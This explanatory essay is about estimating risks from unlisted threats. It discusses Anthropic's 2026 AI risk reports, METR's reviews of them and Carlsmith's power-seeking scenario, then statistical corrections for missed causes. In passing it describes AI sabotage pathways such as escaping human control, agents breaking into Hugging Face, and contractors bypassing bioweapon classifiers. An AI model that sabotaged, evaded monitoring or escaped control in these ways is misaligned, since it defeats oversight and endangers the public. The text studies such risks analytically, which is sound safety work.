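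Repairing a listed weakness lowers the real risk even if the list omits other causes. Suppose a faulty valve would cause one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years. Fixing it removes 40% of the risk if the true total is 1 in 20,000, but only 4% if unlisted accidents bring the total to 1 in 2,000. The repair is equally worthwhile in both cases, but a regulator deciding whether the plant may keep running needs to know which total is correct.

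## How do AI risk assessments depend on the threat models they list?

Reactor engineers can draw on failure rates for pumps and valves, and on thousands of reactor-years of operation. AI developers have much less evidence about whether their newest model could contribute to a catastrophe, because the model may be only a few weeks old. They therefore describe threat models, collect evidence about each one, and often state the result in words such as "low" or "very low".

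In February 2026 the company that makes the Claude models published the first of a planned series of such assessments, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It rated four categories of risk:

| Category | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
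| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low for each of its "priority threat models". These were a few especially salient dangers, and Anthropic didn't claim that they covered every catastrophic risk. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic's next edition, in August, still left cyberattacks out of the core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought a developer has to deal with them in practice.

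### Eight pathways to sabotage

Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that an AI model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The February report examines eight pathways, which involve undermining safety research, planting flaws that would help later models, escaping human control, and interfering with other AI companies or governments.

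For each pathway, Anthropic asks how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave, and what would stop it. The main protections are that the model seems to lack the inclination to misbehave and that people or programs monitor what it does. Anthropic rates the lack of inclination as strong protection on three pathways and moderate on five, and monitoring as moderate on five and weak on three.

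A short section then discusses "other pathways". Anthropic concedes that there are many and that nobody understands the range of possibilities deeply. It claims that the eight pathways, together with any others that involve similar risk factors and face similar protections, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk", but it doesn't try to show that its list is complete.

An unlisted pathway isn't necessarily a gap in the argument. If Claude has no dangerous goals, it won't pursue an unlisted pathway any more than the eight listed ones. The only gaps are pathways that the existing protections don't address, and Anthropic's verdict holds only if that category is small.

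This is a better argument than a bare list would be, because it relies on causes that many pathways share. The drawback is that the pathways can also become dangerous together. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about training, alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), safeguards and capabilities supports the case on most pathways, and that a substantial change in any of these could raise the risk substantially. If Anthropic is wrong about Claude's goals, most of the listed pathways and many unlisted ones become more likely at once.

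Safeguards can also change whether the listed pathways account for "the vast majority" of the risk. Suppose that without any precautions, the listed pathways and closely related ones would carry 90 units of risk and everything else 10. If safeguards designed around the list cut the listed risk by a factor of 100 and leave the rest unchanged, the list accounts for only 0.9 of the remaining 10.9 units, or about 8%. Anthropic's claim could therefore be true of the risk Claude would pose without precautions but false of the remaining risk, which is what the rating describes.

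### METR's reviews

Anthropic also published the sabotage assessment separately, in nearly the same words, as its *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined an unredacted copy. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the rating and agrees that low risk along all eight pathways would indicate low sabotage risk overall. But several of METR's objections concern possibilities that Anthropic had left out of its supporting arguments.

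Anthropic argued that someone would probably notice if misaligned behaviour spread between copies of Claude. METR accepted this for copies running inside the company, but not for copies that customers run, because misalignment might spread among those and then reach the internal copies. METR complained that Anthropic had "assumed away" this threat model without giving reasons.

Anthropic also omitted some possible sources of dangerous goals. It had focused on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. METR pointed out that such goals might also arise earlier, while a model learns to predict text or imitate examples.

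Anthropic revised the sabotage report in March, and METR then dropped both objections along with six others. It kept its request about pathways through other AI companies. An earlier sabotage report, from the summer of 2025, had said that its conclusions would need to be reassessed if another major developer began using Claude on a large scale. The 2026 report left out that condition, and METR wanted it restored because a company with weaker safeguards might give Claude better opportunities for sabotage.

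METR added that it would have been less confident in the rating if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence against routes that would quickly become apparent. It is much weaker evidence against a flaw that Claude plants for a later model to exploit, because one would expect weeks without an incident in that case too.

METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that its model was far from able to fully automate research. METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this speedup could also contribute to catastrophe. Evidence that Claude can't replace Anthropic's researchers does little to rule out this risk, since Claude might still make them much faster.

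The evidence was also thin. It included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic agreed to make changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

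In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's rating but rejected some of the reasoning behind it. A reader who saw only the ratings would not know that METR had found routes to harm that Anthropic had not listed.

### The route that the February report missed

The August report revealed a more serious omission in the assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block conversations about making such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

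About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The February report had listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of its protections, but tens of thousands of people on the feedback platforms had in effect received an exemption without Anthropic vetting them.

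A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The absence of alarms from these platforms in February was therefore no evidence of safety, because there would have been no alarms even if someone had been misusing Claude.

Anthropic wrote in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it revised one of the old ratings. The rating was for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had originally rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and now thinks it was "low" at that time.

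The discovery also led Anthropic to conclude that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web.

### One discovery, two updates

Anyone who learns of this gap should revise their probability that somebody used the platforms to work on a weapon and, separately, their probability that other gaps exist.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms themselves during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

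The search is strong evidence against obvious misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse disguised as red-teaming. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The attacker's questions would then have looked like part of the exercise. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 red-teaming ones, and one of those 378 was malicious, they had an 8% chance of reading it.

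A clean search also doesn't restore the old rating. It is evidence about what people did with their access, but the rating describes the danger Anthropic's models posed in February, when that access was open and nobody at Anthropic was watching it.

The other update concerns the catch-all. Suppose that a reader of the February report gives an 80% chance that Anthropic mapped its safeguards thoroughly and a 20% chance that it did so patchily. She expects a serious overlooked gap to come to light within a year with probability 10% if the mapping was thorough and 60% if it was patchy. When one does, Bayes' theorem gives

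$$P(\text{patchy} \mid \text{gap found}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%$$

Suppose also that the chance of at least one further gap is 5% if the mapping was thorough and 50% if it was patchy. The discovery then raises her probability of a further gap from 14% to 32%.

This is compatible with Earman's "shaving off", in which a new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all. The discovery is also evidence about how good the analyst is at listing hypotheses, which shaving off doesn't cover, and here that evidence raises the catch-all's probability by more than the transfer lowers it.

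The reader can revise her 32% estimate if someone searches for gaps, even without knowing in advance what they are. Suppose an auditor checks whether the classifiers run on every platform, and would catch any further gap four times out of five. If he finds nothing, her estimate falls to about 9%. Such a search is possible because a company's computer systems are finite and people can inspect them, whereas Salmon and Ruhmkorff doubted that scientists could get evidence against an unstated theory. She would learn little from the audit about other kinds of danger, such as a new way to misuse a model whose classifiers are working properly.

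In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic closed off this access the day it found out.

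### The separate change to the misalignment rating

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, formerly called sabotage, to "low". Unlike the revised weapons rating, which corrects the February assessment, this rating applies to the models Anthropic had by July 2026.

The reasons differ too. Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. It gave the same explanation when it later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody had found a missing pathway comparable to the feedback platforms. In the terms Ord and colleagues used for particle accelerators, Anthropic had raised its probability that the argument was flawed.

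thezvi nevertheless uses the weapons correction as a reason to doubt that "very low" was ever plausible for misalignment. The inference is weaker than it would be within a single category, since a switched-off classifier reveals nothing about Claude's goals. It has some force if the same people and procedures produced both assessments, because an oversight in one then lowers confidence in the other.

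### The residual category in the August report

For misalignment, the August report gives the routes outside the list a term of their own. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm. Written as a sum, it is

$$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{uncovered}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Here $R_{\text{covered}}$ is the harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of the eight pathways. $R_{\text{uncovered}}$ is the harm from natural misalignment that acts through any other pathway. $R_{\text{engineered}}$ is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose, for example by planting a hidden trigger in the training data.

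Most of the analysis concerns the covered term. Anthropic argues that this risk is very low, largely because its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret. For the uncovered term, it argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. The LessWrong post's author finds this unsatisfying, understanding the argument to be that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these eight were the best it could come up with.

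The total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, so the verdict depends on the part with the least support. Anthropic rates both the uncovered and the engineered risk as "low". If that means more than "very low", the total must be at least "low", however safe the eight pathways are. thezvi makes this point about the engineered risk, and it applies equally to the uncovered risk. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that its arguments probably still support "very low". A charitable reading is that Anthropic uses "low" loosely, as it did in February when it summarized ratings from "very low" to "low" as "low".

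thezvi accepts that the eight pathways are a reasonable list of things that might go wrong, but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. His objection resembles a familiar rule in machine learning, which is to test a system on examples that nobody used to build it. Anthropic designed precautions with these eight pathways in mind. Success against them would be good evidence about unlisted pathways only if the eight were a held-out test, which its developers had not prepared for. Anthropic can answer that many of its precautions, such as monitoring and training for good character, weren't designed for any single pathway. That helps to the extent that an unexpected danger would still trip the monitors.

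In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. thezvi argues that much of the harm in the events around the hack was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. The August threat model concentrates on intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He considers the incident misalignment in a high-stakes setting but says it fits the eight pathways poorly.

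The February report was broader, listing "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the causes of sabotage. A narrower definition makes a risk easier to analyse, but the excluded accidents remain just as likely and still need to be assessed elsewhere.

The August report also redefined the threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. thezvi considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about a threshold that covers only that scenario.

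### Carlsmith's single scenario

Another way to assess AI risk is to follow one scenario from beginning to end and give each step a number. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. His question was whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He divided the scenario into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

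1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
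5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability that all six happen is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

His numbers also imply where the scenario stops when it doesn't end in catastrophe:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No such systems by 2070 | 35% |
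| No strong incentives to build them | 13% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is not much harder | 31% |
| No enormously damaging power-seeking | 7% |
| Great damage, but humanity keeps or regains power | 8% |
| Humanity loses power without an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| All six steps happen | 5% |

One complaint is that the product counts only the last row, when the other rows could also end in catastrophe. For example, a system might lack the abilities in step 1 and still seize power, or a developer might deploy a dangerous system even though a safe one was easy to build. If there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by another route whenever the main scenario stops, the total risk rises from about 5% to about 10%.

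Carlsmith anticipated this and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps, though he called the adjustment unprincipled. It amounts to giving the other rows a 1 or 2% chance of catastrophe on average. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of structure has the problem backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that many things must go right for a good outcome, so failure at any one of them could bring disaster.

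The other complaint is that the product is too low even for the scenario it describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. People are reluctant to call a step nearly certain, and small underestimates compound when the steps are multiplied. If Carlsmith's first five figures were each a tenth lower than they should be, the right product would be 8.7%.

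People also forget to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps having succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his estimated chances at the fifth should rise. Support theory suggests another bias, since describing every way a step could fail tends to lower people's estimates of the probability that it succeeds.

A defender can reply that multiplying the probabilities is correct when each is conditional on the earlier steps, and that a direct guess at the conclusion depends on the same steps without stating them. Listing steps can also bias an estimate upward, because a detailed and coherent story can seem more probable than it is. One check is to estimate the conclusion directly, or to break the good outcome into steps instead, and see whether the answers agree. If the answers differ, the written steps at least help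 people find where they disagree. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The complaints need different fixes. Better conditional probabilities would correct the last row of the table, but wouldn't add a route that starts from one of the other rows. Adding scenarios to the list wouldn't correct any badly judged step. The complaints overlap when a step isn't necessary, because the chain then requires a step it shouldn't and the list omits a route that skips it.

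In the August report, Anthropic breaks each kind of covered risk into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. For misalignment that is pervasive but unknown, Anthropic says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. thezvi objects that such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably fail too. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 1%, and safeguards normally miss 10% of dangerous behaviour. If the two are independent, the chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is 1 in 1,000. If safeguards would instead miss 80% of dangerous behaviour by a model that had already fooled its testers, the chance is 8 in 1,000.

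## Can unlisted hypotheses be given a number?

Anthropic rated the harm from pathways outside its list as "low" but gave no calculation. To give a number, an analyst needs some evidence about pathways she can't describe. She can draw on her general knowledge of the field, how wrong earlier estimates were, how often new kinds of accident still appear, or a deliberate search for missing pathways.

### A direct judgement

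The simplest procedure is to treat "everything else" as one more entry and judge its probability outright. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on flawed safety arguments, did this in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years from each of these sources:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with aims that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
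| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural disasters and natural pandemics, added together | about 1 in 5,000 |

The entries add up to 19%, or 16% without the unforeseen risks. Leaving those out would make little relative difference, because Ord's estimates for the listed risks are already large. Omitting unforeseen risks would matter far more in a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. They gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance over a century, more than three times their combined figure for all the other risks except AI. Their range for AI was 0 to 10%. Ord's figure for unforeseen risks is 33 times theirs.

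Ord supports his concern by imagining that scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the coming century. They would have missed most of the ones in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and scientists began to discuss artificial intelligence seriously in the 1950s. The idea that humans might warm the climate dates from 1896, but it gained support only much later. By Ord's figures, a list of only natural risks would cover about a thousandth of the total risk he estimates today.

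The share of risk missing from earlier lists can't simply be applied to today's list. If today's list also covered only a thousandth of the total, the listed 16% would imply a total risk of about 16,000%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. Even so, the dangers people noticed most recently look the largest, so those they haven't noticed yet may be larger still.

An analyst could instead assume that the next century will add four risks, just as the last one added nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI. If the new four are as dangerous as Ord thinks the old four are, they add about 14%. If each is only as dangerous as nuclear war, they add 0.4%. Ord's 1 in 30 lies between these figures, but there is no particular reason in the historical record to choose it over 1% or 10%.

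This reference class has only four risks, and their sizes are estimates. None has caused an existential catastrophe. Asteroids and volcanoes look safe partly because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of them, but a new technology has no such record. Any newly discovered danger may therefore look large at first, whether or not it is. The class also leaves out scares that faded, such as the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

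Nuclear winter can be used to argue for leaving either a large or a small probability for unlisted hypotheses. Scientists described it only in the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first bombs, so an existing technology can be dangerous in a way that nobody has noticed. But people had long feared that nuclear war could end humanity, for reasons that now look weaker, so their list of risks already included nuclear war, though with the wrong mechanism. The probability left for unlisted hypotheses therefore depends on how broad the listed ones are, since a heading such as "AI" already covers many routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

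The number also depends on the period it covers. The scientists of 1930 mostly missed dangers from technologies that didn't exist yet. An estimate for the coming century has to allow for such technologies, but a company deciding whether to release a product next month can mostly ignore them. Ord has said he didn't go above 1 in 30 mainly because he expects humanity to be taking existential risk more seriously by the time new dangers arrive.

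Direct judgement works only if people can sense how likely the possibilities they haven't thought of are. The students in the fault-tree experiment gave "all other problems" only about a third of the share it should have had, even though they were judging car trouble, which is much more familiar than the end of civilisation.

### Correcting for past errors

Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind that experiment, also studied how well physicists judge their own uncertainty. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the physicists' 98% interval, when this should have happened for only 2%. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the proportion ranged from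 7% to 57%.

Some of these errors come from causes that nobody had listed. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from the Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN. For the collider's first five years, nobody considered that local trains might affect the measured mass of a particle called the Z boson. Current leaking from an electric railway line flowed through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and altered the magnetic field.

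A record of past errors lets an analyst allow for such causes without identifying them. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, starts with old estimates for which the truth is now known. Write $A$ for an old estimate, $\Delta$ for its reported standard error and $a$ for the true value. The size of the surprise is

$$x = \frac{a - A}{\Delta}$$

In 1961, physicists estimated the mass of the electron at 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 the accepted value was 0.510999, so the 1961 estimate was off by 3.3 standard errors.

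If errors followed a bell curve with the reported width, about 5% of new measurements would differ from the old ones by more than 2 standard errors, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 would differ by more than 4. In Shlyakhter's 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics, 15 to 30% differed by more than 2 standard errors and about 5% by more than 4.

He explains the excess by supposing that the real standard error is $t$ times the reported one. The factor $t$ is at least 1, and the excess $t-1$ follows the positive half of a bell curve whose width is $u$. Averaging over $t$ gives the chance of a surprise larger than $k$ reported standard errors:

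$$P(|x| > k) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{u}\int_1^\infty e^{-(t-1)^2/(2u^2)}\;\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{k}{t\sqrt{2}}\right)dt$$

The erfc term is the chance that a normally distributed error is that large when its real standard error is $t\Delta$. When $u$ is at least 1 and $k$ at least 3, a good approximation is

$$P(|x| > k) \approx e^{-k/(0.7u + 0.6)}$$

The analyst picks the $u$ that fits the record and widens her own range to match. For physical measurements, $u$ was about 1, which stretches a 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors either side to 3.8. Forecasts did worse, with a $u$ of about 3 for both the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and American energy projections for 1990.

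| Size of surprise, in reported standard errors | Bell curve | $u = 1$ | $u = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 3 | 0.27% | 10% | 33% |
| more than 4 | 0.006% | 5% | 23% |
| more than 6 | 0.0000002% | 1% | 11% |

Suppose engineers build a sea wall six standard errors higher than their estimate of the worst flood, and the worst flood is equally likely to be above or below that estimate. The bell curve gives a 1 in a billion chance that the flood will top the wall. The chance is about 1 in 200 with $u = 1$ and about 1 in 20 with $u = 3$.

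Shlyakhter recommends applying the correction after the ordinary analysis and stating it separately, so that a reader can undo it. He admits that analysts usually have only a partly relevant record. The method assumes that today's experts err about as often and as badly as the ones in the record, and for the sea wall, choosing a different record changes the answer tenfold. It would be hard to say whether errors in flood forecasts are more like those in measurements of the electron's mass or those in projections of a country's population.

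Shlyakhter left out the largest surprises, which is a worse problem for estimating catastrophic risks. He dropped every case that was off by ten standard errors or more. In the physics data, he did this to exclude major mistakes. In the population projections, the rule removed 50 of the 164 countries.

These exclusions matter a great deal when an analyst applies the correction to a small probability. Suppose her best estimate of a risk is 1 in a million a year, and she puts the standard error at a factor of 3. If her errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the average over the risk's possible values is about 2 in a million. With $u = 1$, the average is about 50 in a million. More than half of that average comes from errors larger than ten standard errors, which are missing from Shlyakhter's data.

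Bailey's much larger study suggests that such errors are more common than the formula allows. He compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and tests in which many laboratories measured the same thing, and kept the outliers. The formula with $u = 1$ gives less than a 0.05% chance of a surprise beyond ten standard errors. In Bailey's main groups of data, between 0.3% and 4.2% of comparisons disagreed by that much, though his measure differs slightly because he compared pairs of measurements using their combined uncertainty. In the worst case, a laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of less than 1, when the true value was about 31.

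The tails also differ in shape. Bailey found that the chance of a disagreement larger than $k$ standard errors falls roughly as a power of $k$, often close to $1/k^2$. At $1/k^2$, a disagreement of more than 20 standard errors is only four times less likely than one of more than 10, compared with about 2,000 times less likely under Shlyakhter's approximation with $u = 1$. Bailey notes that earlier studies with tails like Shlyakhter's had also excluded some measurements.

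Experts outside physics are overconfident too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Because experts can also be too sure that something will happen, this record of overconfidence is no reason to raise every estimate of danger.

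Past errors are also more useful for judging the accuracy of estimated numbers than for judging the risk from routes the analysis missed. Errors in past flood estimates can show that a sea wall may be too low, because someone eventually measures the flood's height. Past errors are less useful for checking a yearly risk of 1 in a million, because nobody can observe its true value. They also don't show how much of the total risk to set aside for a fire that the analysis leaves out.

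### Counting the causes seen once

An incident log provides more information about missing routes. Suppose a plant has recorded 40 incidents. Ten causes appeared once each, five appeared twice, and four appeared five times each. The engineers' list of 19 causes covers every incident so far. How likely is the next incident to have a cause that isn't on the list?

I. J. Good, the statistician who suggested conditional bets to Barnard, published an answer in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

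$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases and $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. For the plant it is 10/40, or 25%.

This works because each incident can be compared with the other 39. Its cause would be new to someone who had seen only those 39 if it appears exactly once in the full log. This is true of 10 of the 40 incidents, so a quarter of them would have been surprises.

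The algebra is short. Let kind $i$ have probability $p_i$ in each case. The chance that kind $i$ hasn't appeared in $N$ cases is $(1-p_i)^N$, so the expected probability of all the unseen kinds together is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^N$$

A kind appears exactly once in $N$ cases with probability $N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

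The two sums differ only by one factor of $1-p_i$, so the estimate is very slightly too high on average. The method doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or what the unseen ones are. This is an advance on asking someone to guess the catch-all, and it explains why the method is popular with ecologists counting species and linguists counting words.

The estimate is rough because the log has so few incidents. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so anything from about 5% to 45% is plausible. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide causes. If four of the ten causes seen only once were different valve faults, and the engineers merged them into one cause, "valve failure", $n_1$ would drop to 6 and the estimate to 15%.

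The derivation assumes that each case is an independent draw from a source that doesn't change, which is doubtful for catastrophes. Engineers try to fix whatever caused the last accident, so the listed causes become rarer and the next accident is more likely to have an unlisted cause than the formula predicts. One event can also produce several cases, as when the tsunami at Fukushima led to three meltdowns. If analysts count these as three draws, their shared cause no longer counts as one that has appeared only once, and the estimated chance of an unlisted cause falls. New technology changes the source, and an attacker may deliberately choose a route that nobody is watching.

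Catastrophes themselves are usually too few for this formula to be useful. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had three different causes, so $n_1/N$ is 3/3, and the formula makes it certain that the next major accident will have a new cause. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Counting minor incidents gives analysts more data, but only about how often incidents happen. The 25% is the share of incidents that have new causes, and their share of the danger could be very different. Suppose the plant logs four incidents a year, three with familiar causes and one with a new cause. The log doesn't record how likely each was to become a catastrophe. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 for every incident, the yearly risk is 4 in 10,000, and a quarter of it comes from new causes. If the chance is instead 1 in 100 for the incident with a new cause,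 perhaps because the operators don't recognise it, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100, and new causes account for 97% of it.

A cause that is very rare but always disastrous would not show up in the log either. If it produced 1 in 10,000 incidents, it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind. But it would give this plant a yearly disaster risk of 4 in 10,000, as much as all the other causes combined in the milder example.

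### Writing scenarios and pricing them

An analyst can try to imagine incidents instead of waiting for them. The US government already asks insurers to do something like this for terrorism. One exercise involves a kind of attack that nobody has ever carried out, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The government specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the area of contamination, and each large insurer estimates what it would have to pay.

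Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent version of this exercise for advanced AI. They sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed scenario, which moves an event from the third group to the second. A separate group of underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, then estimates how often the event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to its total, publishes it and writes another scenario.

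For each kind of event $k$, let $\lambda_k$ be the expected number of events a year and $\xi_k$ the average loss when one happens. The estimated yearly loss is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{observed}} \hat\lambda_k\,\hat\xi_k \;+ \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{imagined}} \hat\lambda_k\,\hat\xi_k$$

For an observed kind of event, $\hat\lambda_k$ is the number of past events divided by the number of years, and $\hat\xi_k$ is their average cost. For an imagined kind, the underwriters supply both figures.

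Suppose an industry has had two accidents in 20 years, costing an average of $500 million each. Based on that record alone, the expected loss is $50 million a year. The agency then writes two scenarios, and underwriters estimate the yearly chance and cost of each. The first has a 1 in 200 chance and would cost $20 billion, which adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost $100 billion, which adds $10 million. The estimate more than triples, to $160 million a year.

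Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but still has a probability $\pi$ of noticing an imagined event. On average, she leaves out $(1-\pi)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k$ for each kind. With a $\pi$ of 30%, her estimate in the example would average $83 million, which is $77 million too low. But this gap is measured from the underwriters' own figures, so it shows only that leaving out the scenarios gives a lower number than including them. It is a reason to include them only if the underwriters are about right. Carpenter and colleagues do allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assume that these average out to zero.

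The agency and the underwriters work separately so that a frightening story can still get a low probability. Someone who has spent weeks making a scenario vivid and coherent is poorly placed to judge its likelihood, and support theory suggests that the detail alone could inflate their estimate. Carpenter and colleagues worry about a scenario so alarming that it would lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology. In their model, separation helps if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who ignores the exercise may be more accurate.

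Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios that include a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. Such a scenario can be useful even if its estimated probability is badly wrong, because it may suggest a new precaution.

The proposal has not been tried, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it. The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only part of it, because insurers mainly estimate their losses in that exercise, not the likelihood of the attack. An underwriter can work out from her own records what a contaminated city centre would cost, but she has far less evidence for how many such attacks to expect per century, and nothing will correct her estimate if the attack never happens.

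The model also makes simplifying assumptions that may not hold for AI. In the model, events arrive independently, although one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. Scenario writers may favour dramatic stories or dangers from fields they know. Publishing a scenario could help someone carry it out, and a misaligned AI system might prefer routes that its overseers haven't described.

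The unimagined group still has no number. Carpenter and colleagues treat it as something their method can't estimate, and they warn that speculation could make an analyst overconfident that little of it is left. Under their stopping rule, the agency should write another scenario as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost, but that benefit also depends on what nobody has imagined yet.

### When finding nothing is informative

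Suppose the scenario writers run out of ideas. They may have covered all the important dangers, or they may only have reached the limits of their imagination. Let $m$ be the probability, before a search, that a serious route is missing from the list, and let $d$ be the chance that the search would find it if it exists. After a fruitless search, the probability that a route is missing is

$$\frac{m\,(1-d)}{m\,(1-d) + (1-m)}$$

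With an $m$ of 30%, the results are:

| Chance that a search finds a missing route | After one fruitless search | After five independent fruitless searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% | 1% |
| 80% | 8% | 0.01% |

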